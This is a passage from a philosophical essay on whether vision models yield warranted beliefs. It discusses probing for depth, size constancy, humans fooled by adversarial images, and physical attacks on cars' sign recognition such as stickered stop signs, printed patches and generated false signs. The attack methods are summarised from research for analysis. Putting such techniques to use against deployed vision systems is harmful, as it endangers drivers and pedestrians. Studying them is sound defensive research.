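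Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, tested newer models on rendered scenes in which measuring the picture often gave the wrong answer. In one scene, a pink cube stood nearer the camera than a gap between two other objects. The cube was 132 pixels wide in the image and the gap 60, but in the scene the cube was 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit through the gap. When Dan added a scale map of the scene from above, all three answered that it would.

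The statements covered five relations, such as "taller" and "fits", and for each relation a simple cue in the picture pointed to the correct answer exactly half the time. The three models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the cue was right. Excluding two relations whose misleading items were also hard for other reasons, the difference was 7 to 29 points. The models answered 99% to 100% correctly when given the objects' coordinates and definitions of the relations, so they could reason about a layout but often failed to get it from the picture.

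Size constancy mattered most when a distant object looked narrow enough to fit but wasn't. In scenes of medium difficulty, a simple program that scaled widths by distance got about 93% of these cases right. Opus 5.5 got about 83% right, GPT-5.5 about 47% and Gemini about 43%, on only 30 items each. With more time to reason, GPT-5.5 improved from 33% to 57% on misleading "fits" items. This complicates using constancy as a test, because Burge's formation principles are automatic. A model that works out the layout by reasoning about perspective may have inferred the size of the gap without perceiving it.

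Dan also had the models draw each scene from above and measured how far they corrected the picture's compression of depth. Let $c$ be the ratio of depth to width, relative to the true layout, in a map copied straight from the picture, and $m$ the same ratio in the model's map. The constancy index for a scene is

$$\frac{\ln(m/c)}{\ln(1/c)}$$

The index is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for an undistorted map. In the hardest scenes, a typical copy kept 0.30 of the depth and a typical map by Opus 5.5 kept 0.64, so its index is $\ln(0.64/0.30)/\ln(1/0.30)$, or about 0.63. Gemini scored 0.37 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.12. Dan estimates about 0.5 for people, based on an older experiment with real scenes.

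A humanlike score does not show that a model works the way people do. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, repeats the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, though their mechanisms have nothing in common. It is also unclear what the index measures here. On misleading "fits" items, Opus 5.5's maps hardly predicted its own answers, so it may have no single layout that guides both.

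One source of these errors is the rule that things higher in a picture are farther away, which holds in most photographs. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, found that 81% of the depth questions in one collection of photographs fit this rule and 11% went against it. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73% of the first group correctly and 42% of the second. The researchers also rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling, where height no longer predicts distance. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 0.78 when the rule gave the right answer and 0.36 when it gave the wrong one.

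A model that uses height as a cue may still track distance. People use it too, and Burge's formation principles also work by favouring likely causes. But these models often follow the cue even when other evidence in the picture contradicts it. They are still reliable in ordinary conditions. In Dan's tests on photographs, the three commercial models correctly judged which of two objects was closer 95% to 98% of the time. That is a good basis for a user's belief, even if the models rely on height more than they should.

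Apparent size has a less consistent effect. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) reports that enlarging an isolated object by 40% left the median estimate unchanged for all 12 models. The models may be showing constancy, but their estimates would be just as stable if they recognised the object and recalled a typical figure.

### Depth in a network trained on labels

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, looked for information about depth inside a vision transformer rather than in its answers. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and updates a list of numbers for each square, layer by layer. The model had 12 layers and 768 numbers per square, and it was trained only on labels for what each picture showed, not on distances.

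Sanghavi used a *probe*, a simple program that learns to read a property from a network's internal states while the network stays fixed. The probe multiplied the 768 numbers by weights and added a constant to estimate the distance to whatever was in the square. On indoor photographs, its average error was 0.875 metres at layer 8, compared with 1.12 metres for a network with random weights. The random network probably did as well as it did because even untrained states carry the square's position, and things near the bottom of an indoor photograph tend to be closer. The trained network's lower error shows that training added some readable information about depth.

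Sanghavi also reports that information about edges peaks at layer 5 and information about depth at layer 8. This is weak evidence that the network computes depth after edges, because the depth error was the same at both layers to the precision given.

*Ablation* means removing part of a network's state to see what depends on it. When Sanghavi removed the component along the probe's direction (the combination of numbers the probe reads) at layer 8, the error rose by 83%, to 1.60 metres. Across the layers, the rise ranged from 49% to 165%. Removing random directions at layer 8 made almost no difference.

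Most of this result follows from how a linear probe works, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that depth lies along a single direction. Removing the component that the probe reads leaves only the constant, so the probe gives every square the same distance. A random direction in 768 dimensions hardly overlaps with the probe's, so removing it changes little. Training a new probe after the ablation would show whether depth was still readable from other directions. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows what the probe depends on, not that the network uses depth to classify pictures.

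*Activation patching* copies part of a network's internal state for one picture into its processing of another. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of pictures with very different depths, replaced only the component along the depth direction, and measured the effect on probes at later layers. After a change at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, only 12% remained at the next layer. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. But later probes may read a somewhat different direction, in which case the effect would shrink even if the network kept the altered component. To show that depth matters to the network's own task, one would have to change the depth component and see whether the label changes.

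### Readable but unused

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, rendered scenes in which the closer of two objects was higher in the picture, so that the height rule gave the wrong answer. A probe of Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states identified the closer object 99.0% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 42.8% of the time.

They had fitted the probe on scenes where neither apparent size nor height alone predicted which object was closer. To check that the probe depended on the picture, they replaced photographs in which height was misleading with a grey image, and its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%. These controls matter because depth may be easy to calculate from ordinary measurements of the picture. In Dan's scenes, a probe of a smaller Qwen model explained 93% of the variation in depth, but a flexible program given only pixel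 measurements explained 95%. That probe showed that depth information reached the language part of the model, but it didn't show that the model had computed anything the measurements didn't already contain.

A network can leave information unused even when a probe can read it, because the two are trained differently. The researcher trains the probe on correct distances and specifies which objects to compare. The network's later layers have learned only what helps produce good answers, and in ordinary photographs the height rule is often good enough. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) gives evidence that models rely on it. Reversing the vision encoder's code for height changed a larger share of the depth answers that had followed the rule than of those that had not, by 25 to 36 percentage points.

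Zou and Marttinen then strengthened the depth signal. They read the order of the two objects from the model's states and pushed those states further apart in the same direction, without supplying the right answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the misleading scenes rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, so this signal can affect the answer. With the same method, Gemma-4-12B's accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 37.6%, and it fell slightly on the corresponding photographs.

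If the depth signal counts as a perceptual state, a wrong answer of this kind comes from an error after perception, because the state itself was accurate. The answer wasn't based on the depth state, so it cannot get its warrant from that state. Any warrant would have to come from the height rule, which is fairly reliable in ordinary photographs but not in scenes designed to defeat it.

### Shape and texture

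Image classifiers once seemed to respond mainly to texture. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that the networks mostly classified them by texture, while people mostly use overall shape. Such a network might recognise a barn by its boards without detecting its outline.

More recent networks give a different result on a related test. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that probes trained on the internal states of 25 networks could tell the main object from its background in ordinary photographs. The best probes classified about 98% of the image squares correctly. The researchers then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours and applied the same probes without retraining. For several networks, accuracy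 did not drop. Most of the probes also tended to classify regions that were surrounded or bulged outwards as the object, as people do, even when the shapes were random and unrecognisable.

Most networks trained to recognise objects lost more accuracy than the others, so the old worry may still apply to a barn classifier. Probes of early layers did fairly well on photographs but close to chance on the altered pictures, which shows how a probe can succeed by using a superficial correlation. The experiment is better evidence that networks track shape than a test on photographs alone, because the outline stayed the same while nearly everything inside it changed. But the outline is still part of the proximal input, since a flat cut-out has one too. The experiment also did not test whether the networks use this information to recognise anything.

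### Attacks on depth estimates

An adversarial perturbation is almost the reverse of a constancy test, since it can change a model's answer while barely changing the image. A model can therefore answer consistently across every change of light and distance found in photographs and still fail when someone deliberately alters the pixels.

Several attacks target programs that estimate distance from a single image. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes simulated marks on a camera lens that made three such programs place objects closer or farther away. In one daytime test, marks designed to make vehicles seem farther away kept 69% of their effect on new scenes and vehicles. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes projecting light onto real objects, which made parts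 of them disappear from the estimated depth map. In both cases, the estimate changed while the true distance stayed the same, so these programs lack constancy under those conditions.

A network's states may still contain the correct distance when its estimate is wrong. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) comes closer to testing this, though it uses ordinary image changes rather than attacks. It reports larger depth errors on altered images when a one-layer program reads distance from the states of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. Such a program is much like a probe, so the changes made depth harder to read in the way the program had learned. A program trained on altered images might still recover it.

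A more direct experiment would attack a model's answer about distance, then use a previously fitted probe to read depth from its internal states. If the probe were still right, the attack would have worked as the misleading height cue did, by changing how the model gets from depth to an answer. The attacker could then target the probe as well. A linear probe adds up many small contributions, so it may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack as a linear classifier. Depth information that survives an accidental conflict between cues might therefore not survive an attack aimed at it.

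## People shown adversarial images

Researchers usually define an adversarial perturbation as a change to an image that looks innocuous to people. Since 2018, several groups have tested how far that is true. Their results matter here because human vision is the standard example of a process that produces warranted beliefs. If similar attacks also work on people, a machine's failures under attack seem a weaker reason to deny that its beliefs can be warranted.

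### A brief glimpse

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people altered photographs for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). A burst of high-contrast noise followed, and people then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers had computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 units out of 255, eight times the limit for the dog on the steps. Someone with more time could see the perturbation and would generally still recognise the original animal.

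People made more mistakes with these pictures than with pictures where the same perturbation was turned upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) seem to report the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points, with an effect size of 0.66 (Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores).

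People might have made the extra mistakes only because the perturbation hid something important. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both available answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" with a choice between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's target significantly more than half the time in all three groups of images, so the perturbation was pushing them in the same direction as the networks. When the researchers split the answers by speed, the bias was significant only among the quicker ones. Hidden detail may still explain part of the first result, because 50 people who judged cats and dogs without a time limit also made slightly more mistakes on the altered pictures (13.5% against 8.9%).

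### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) let 1,800 people online view images for as long as they liked. Many were "fooling" images, meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 such patterns and guessed which of two labels a machine had given each one. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In another experiment, people said what each picture was, choosing from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone report that 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance.

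That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a person counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on just 2 of the 48 images, and that 45% of people guessing at random would have done so. The average person agreed with the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. With altered handwritten digits, where people had to name a digit other than the obvious one, average agreement was 16%, compared with 11% by chance.

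Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiment with harder alternatives. For example, a network had classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other options. On ten images of this kind, 100 people chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With randomly chosen alternatives, another group chose it 49.8% of the time. People seem to have made educated guesses from colour and outline, except on a few patterns that look like the object, such as one of a chain-link fence.

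### Small changes without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 units, and left the pictures on the screen until people answered. In three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 people, each person saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. In the last experiment, the two versions were perturbed towards different wrong classes. For example, a person might have to choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

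With a change of 2 units, people chose the picture the attacker intended 52% of the time. The effect is small (*d* = 0.18) but too consistent to be due to chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the intended picture 85.3% of the time.

People rarely misclassified these pictures when they saw them one at a time, even at 16 units, so presumably nobody believed that the omelette was a cat. The perturbations slightly influenced judgements of likeness, but the experiment doesn't show that they produced false beliefs. It supports the idea that some perturbations contain real signs of their targets, since human vision also responds to them a little.

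### Attacks borrowed from robust networks

The effects are far larger when the attacker computes the perturbation on a network trained to resist attacks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested 119 people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". When the attacker only wanted people to stop giving the original answer, about 90% of answers changed. When the attacker wanted a particular answer, people gave it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers.

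Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall size of the change to 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 pixel values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart on this measure, and the greatest possible distance is 388. A change of 30 spread evenly would move each value by about 0.077, or 20 units out of 255. That is five times the limit for the dog on the steps, but random changes of the same overall size do not change people's answers.

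Giving people up to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often they stopped giving the original answer. But perturbations had to be about twice as large for people as for a similar robust network to disrupt both equally often.

### Looking like a dog and looking like it is a dog

Zhou and Firestone suggest that classifiers lack a distinction people routinely make between resembling something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and someone who points out the likeness doesn't believe the cloud is a dog. A classifier has to pick whichever label on its list fits best. If a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list, "bagel" is a reasonable choice. Buckner takes up this suggestion. On this view, networks may model human judgements of similarity quite well but have never been trained to tell the two kinds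 of appearance apart.

On this view, the mistake is to read "bagel" as a report that a bagel is present, and the classifier was not wrong about the blob. The insurer's clerk may be making a similar mistake if the network was trained to pick the label that best fits a photograph and the clerk wants to know what is on the farm.

The excuse works well for meaningless patterns, because every label on the list is wrong, but badly for the altered farmhouse, which still looks to people much more like a farmhouse than a barn. It also works badly for images like the orange curve. When people were given similar-looking alternatives, they chose the machine's label for ten such images only slightly more often than chance. The excuse doesn't cover Qwen3-VL's answer that there was a cat and no dog, because the model could have described something as merely resembling a cat. Engineers could also remove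 the excuse by training a classifier to label clouds, toys and meaningless patterns "none of these".

### When the right label changes

Some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust network with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, each changed by up to 8 units. The network misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those pictures. The three people gave the original label about 64% of the time on average.

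Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest did not clearly show anything. These shares are rough because the panel of three colleagues was small.

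Suppose one of the 280 images began as a photograph of a deer and now looks like a cat to everybody. The benchmark counts "cat" as an error. That answer is false as a report of what stood in front of the camera, but it seems correct as a description of the picture, as it would be for a painting of a cat on a canvas that once showed a deer.

The clerk cares about what stood in front of the camera. If an attacker alters a photograph of a farmhouse until everyone sees a barn, a network that reports a barn is right about the picture but wrong about the farm, the reverse of the hidden barn case. Opening the photograph no longer gives the clerk a defeater and instead seems to confirm the report. The clerk would need other evidence, such as a second photograph or a record of where the file came from.

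Elsayed and colleagues could say that people in a hurry were mistaken, because people with enough time still saw the original animal. They warned that anyone who wanted to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than human labels. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment comes close to that case. Their subjects may have misperceived a picture of a dog, or it may have become a picture of a bird. Their experiment had the largest effect, but it is therefore not the clearest evidence that people misperceive pictures, although the subjects would certainly have been wrong about what the camera had photographed.

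### The argument from parity

Buckner remarks that, in light of such experiments, vulnerability to attack "might not be so unusual, after all". This suggests an argument from parity:

1. Human vision gives people warrant for beliefs about what they see.
2. Someone who chooses the input carefully can fool human vision.
3. So the fact that someone can fool a process in this way does not by itself show that the process gives no warrant.

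The argument is sound if human vision gives warrant at all, and painted mules alone would establish the second premise. The experiments show that specks computed to fool networks also influence people. This helps against a critic who replies that people fall only for good disguises, whereas networks fall for specks that have nothing to do with the object. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it sometimes errs on noisy or naturally varying inputs with enough dimensions. They add that people and networks need not fall for the same adversarial examples.

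Even given parity, a particular network produces warranted beliefs only if it is reliable in the relevant conditions and its states are about the right things. People are also much harder to fool with small changes, as the gap between 52% and 85.3% shows. That gap may exaggerate the difference. An attacker can compute a network's gradients but not a brain's, so researchers have to try to fool people with perturbations designed for something else.

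For a reliabilist, how often attacks occur also matters, so a network can be easier to fool than a person and still lose less reliability to attacks. If every attack fools the network, but only one in a thousand of the pictures it sees is an attack, it misjudges an extra 0.1% of pictures. If only a fifth of attacks fool the person, but one in ten of the pictures they see is an attack, they misjudge an extra 2%.

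### Errors no person would make

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, object to judging machines and people by the same count of errors. They use an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which Roger sorts photographs by whether they show cubes. He is nearly always right, but occasionally he labels a cube as something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should lower our confidence in Roger's other answers, however good his record. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call errors of this kind "strange". They imagine a medical AI that is right in 990 cases out of 1,000 and an oncologist who is right in 950. They deny that the AI's verdict must be better justified when the two disagree.

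A reliabilist can reply that the AI's record already includes its ten errors, so marking it down again because they are strange counts them twice. Strange errors may do more harm. That is a reason to be careful about acting on a verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict less likely to be true.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue more convincingly that people have some idea when to expect each other's mistakes, because they make the same sorts of mistakes themselves. Suppose that 200 of the oncologist's 1,000 cases are recognisably borderline, and that 48 of her 50 errors are among them. She is then right in 798 of the 800 clear cases, or 99.75%. If the AI's errors are spread evenly, it is right in 99% of the clear cases, so her judgement deserves more confidence in those cases despite her worse overall record. A reliabilist can accept this by assessing each process on clear cases only. But that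 requires knowing which cases are clear, and nobody yet knows how to sort photographs in this way for a network.

The experiments complicate the claim that no person would make such errors. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test, people shared the robust network's wrong answer on about 280 of the 2,629 pictures. But 1,902 of the 2,629 (72%) were still recognisable enough to pass the test of validity, so most of the network's errors still fit the claim. Errors that people made after only a glimpse don't count against Rathkopf and Heinrichs, who compare machines with people in favourable conditions.

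They hope that a general theory of how networks produce artefacts, of the kind Buckner wants, will make strange errors easier to prevent. *The strangest error*, an undated blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, replies that no such theory is possible. The theory would have to predict a network's artefacts without running the network, which the post's author thinks would require solving Goodman's riddle about "green" and "grue". The author agrees that strange errors are a problem for reliabilism, and suspects that removing one will only allow another to arise.

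Expecting a theory to list every future error asks too much, and the clerk doesn't need such a list. Engineers can already predict some failures. In a narrow network, for example, overlaps between classes indicated which other classes an attack would disturb. A rule that identified the kinds of photograph the network tends to get wrong would help the clerk in the same way that a recognisably borderline case helps the oncologist's patients.

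## Altered stop signs, in the laboratory and in cars on sale

An attacker can seldom edit the images a car's camera produces, but anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. To fool the car's vision system, the sticker has to work across many images as the car approaches, at changing distances and angles and in varying light. Until 2017 it was unclear whether any pattern could do that.

### Patterns that survive a change of view

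An ordinary adversarial perturbation often stops working once somebody prints it and photographs it from a new angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by searching for a pattern that works on average over many views. In the notation used earlier, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\left[\,L\big(v(x+\delta),\, t\big)\,\right]$$

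while keeping the visible change small. Each $v$ is a randomly chosen view. A program turns the object, moves it nearer or farther away, changes the light and adds camera noise before the network receives the picture. The search draws new views at each step and adjusts the pattern to lower the average loss.

This works for much the same reason that aligned changes defeat a linear classifier while random ones cancel. A fine speckle may push the network towards the target from one position and away from it from another. Over 100 views, effects with random signs typically average out to a tenth of their size in a single view. A broad dark bar may have a weaker effect in a single view, but averaging doesn't reduce that effect if it is the same in every view. The search therefore ends up with features like the bar, although people can see them more easily. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern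 generally had to be stronger to cover a wider range of views.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a computed colour pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else incorrect in 16, and as a turtle in 2. The classifier labelled a baseball with another such pattern as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. It correctly classified every photograph of the unaltered prints.

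In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a patch to work across different scenes as well as different views. Their program pasted the patch onto random photographs, at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it until networks classified the photographs as "toaster". An attacker can print such a patch without knowing what else will be in the scene. One network classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch was also on the table. The patch was less effective against a phone app they had not designed it for, and worked there only if it filled much of the picture.

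When the network outputs "toaster", it may be mislabelling the patch rather than the banana. Brown and colleagues note that these networks must give a single label to a photograph of several objects, so they learn to label the most prominent one. They expected a system that labels each object separately to call the patch a toaster without changing the banana's label. If they are right, the network can still recognise bananas, and the attack only adds a more prominent object to the photograph.

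### The stickered stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a network to misread an object that was still in plain view, whereas a patch on a table adds an object to the scene. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to pass for graffiti. To choose where the stickers would go, they first ran the search over the whole sign, then restricted it to the areas where the changes were concentrated. They averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated views, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

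Their first target was a classifier that chose among 17 American signs and labeled 91% of its test images correctly. It labeled the clean stop sign correctly every time, but it labeled the stickered one "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, labeled a stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of the positions and misclassified it in 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

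The first classifier ranked "stop" second in 13 of the 15 positions, sometimes with a score close to that of the top label. A user who saw both labels would have had some warning.

The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. With looser, partly random crops, one classifier was wrong 90% of the time and gave the attacker's intended answer 70% of the time. The other was wrong 100% of the time and gave the intended answer 60% of the time.

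At about the same time, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving camera sees a sign many times, so a car can misread it at one distance and still get most frames right. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half. At the shorter distance, a standard detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered by one method. At the longer distance it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration made almost no difference, but the detector was also missing most of the clean signs. Distance did not always reduce the effect, since signs altered by another method, aimed at a classifier, did much worse from farther away (7%, against 30% for clean signs).

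Unlike those patterns, Eykholt's came from averaging over views. The same group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors on Eykholt's own pictures and videos, and both found the stickered signs about as well as real ones. A detector has to locate the sign in the whole scene before labelling it, and it frames the sign slightly differently each time. They argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers had not really survived a change of view. But Eykholt and colleagues had computed their stickers for two small classifiers, so the failure on detectors showed only that these stickers did not transfer. By December, three of the four objectors had made physical signs that fooled both detectors, though the signs needed large changes,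 as Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) report in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

The October paper also raised a puzzle that bears on perceptual constancy. If a stickered sign gives the same wrong answer from many distances and angles, the network's errors follow a pattern across viewpoints, though nobody trained it to make errors. One explanation is that training on many views of real signs taught the network to ignore viewpoint, and that it still does so when it misreads a sign. The misreading would then show the same constancy as a correct reading, which by Burge's criterion is a reason to call it a misperception of the sign rather than a mere reaction to pixels. Lu and colleagues favoured cropping as the explanation. The attacker's search may also account for some of the constancy, since it keeps only patterns that fool the network consistently.

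### Cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition. The attack was on one system, so it didn't show how many others would fail. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from brands that sell well in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt's, that aim to hide a sign from the system. They set up altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph.

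The attacks succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack and failed every time in the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against systems the attacks were not designed for. Both successes were against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and that car still read every altered speed limit sign.

Wang and colleagues think that part of the reason is a kind of memory. They showed the cars a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. A car like this needs only one good look. Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ on each of $m$ stretches of the approach, independently. The chance of hiding a real sign, and the chance of getting a false one onto the display, are

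$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{m}, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1-(1-p)^{m}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign 33% of the time but produces a false one more than 99.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues attacked a detector whose workings they knew, Eykholt's method hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but they estimate that it would hide the sign on only 6.6% of approaches. So the moving-camera objection was a good one for attacks that hide signs, but a moving camera makes false signs easier to produce.

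The memory cannot be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car that failed twice had it. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but every combination gave the same result three times in a row, which suggests that an attack tends to work on the whole approach or not at all. Perhaps patterns computed on public models don't carry over to most commercial ones, but only the manufacturers can inspect the commercial models to check.

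False signs have done much better than hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art, some with pandas in them. They drove two production cars past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that wasn't there. When they showed such pictures to 121 people, 21% said there was a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. The memory would lead one to expect false signs to work better than hiding attacks, but the method and the cars were different too. Neither group tested whether a car on sale would mistake one sign for another, as Eykholt's classifiers did.

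Ma and colleagues also generated stop sign pictures with one feature left out. Without the word "STOP", people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the pictures and the detector detected one in 82%. Without the shape, the detector's figure fell to 62%. People seem to rely mainly on the word, and the detector more on shape and colour. The detector's response to such a picture is rather like the toad's response to Ewert's cardboard strip. On Neander's theory, the detector's state might be about red, roughly octagonal things, in which case responding to a red octagonal panda is not a mistake. On Millikan's or Shea's theory it is a mistake, because the purpose of detecting stop signs is to stop where required, and a panda does not mark such a place.

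### From misreading to driving

A car's vision model may make an error that doesn't change how the car drives. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians walked together carrying parts of an adversarial pattern, and in several tests the vision model often reported a stop sign but the car did not stop. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes a patch on a simulated road that made a driving program stop the car in all three trials, but only when the researchers had designed the patch for the simulator's lighting.

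Some newer programs plan a path directly from camera images, without a separate step that reads signs. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four of these programs, using recorded drives. For one program, a single patch raised the rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one drive, a patch of random texture did no systematic harm, so the chosen pattern mattered, not just the presence of a patch.

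*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that OpenPilot, a driver assistance program, was highly vulnerable to these patches in simulations that included emergency braking and a simulated driver. OpenPilot also braked late and hard behind other cars without an attack. On theories that measure reliability in normal conditions, its beliefs therefore had less warrant even before an attack.

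### Which process?

When a car reads a stickered stop sign on Mill Street, it is reading a sign, reading a sign in this city, and reading a stickered sign. All three descriptions are correct, but each gives a different success rate, so a reliabilist has to choose among them. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Suppose a system reads 98% of clean signs correctly and 20% of altered ones. If a share $a$ of the signs are altered, its overall reliability is

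$$R(a) = 0.98(1-a) + 0.20a = 0.98 - 0.78a$$

This stays above 0.90 as long as $a$ is below 0.08/0.78, or about a tenth.

| Process | Share of signs altered | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading signs in this country | 1 in 1,000 | 0.979 |
| Reading signs in this city | 1 in 20 | 0.941 |
| Reading signs on this street | 4 in 10 | 0.668 |
| Reading altered signs | all | 0.20 |
| Reading clean signs | none | 0.98 |

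If warrant requires a reliability of 0.90, the system's report on a stickered sign is warranted when we measure reliability over all the city's signs, but not when we measure it over the street's signs alone. The system meets the threshold citywide even though it will probably misread any altered sign it encounters.

Making the system more robust raises the limit. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test with two paper bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four ordinary networks were right in 6 of 16 photographs, and specially trained versions were right in 12. Sixteen photographs are too few for a firm rate, and the researchers had not designed the bars to fool the specially trained versions. But if a system read 75% of altered signs correctly instead of 20%, its overall reliability would stay above 0.90 until about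 a third of the signs were altered.

A network is not a much easier case than a brain, even though engineers can write down exactly what it computes. The computation is the same for every sign on every street, so it doesn't determine which signs to count when judging reliability. Choosing the narrowest description of the process doesn't work either. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same pixels, so "reading exactly this image of this sign" is either always right or always wrong. Every true report would then come from a perfectly reliable process, and no false report could be warranted.

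Engineers face the same choice when they decide what to measure. Wang and colleagues estimate that, under Eykholt's attack, the detector finds the stop sign in 43% of frames but on 93% of approaches. A driver needs the second figure, because the display shows signs, not frames.

"Reading stickered signs" is ambiguous because the stickers may be ordinary vandalism, as most are, or a computed pattern. Suppose that 5 in 100 stickered signs carry a computed pattern, and that the system reads the rest as well as it reads clean signs. Its reliability on stickered signs is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.94. A driver who sees stickers usually can't tell which kind they are, so seeing them is a weak reason to distrust the car.

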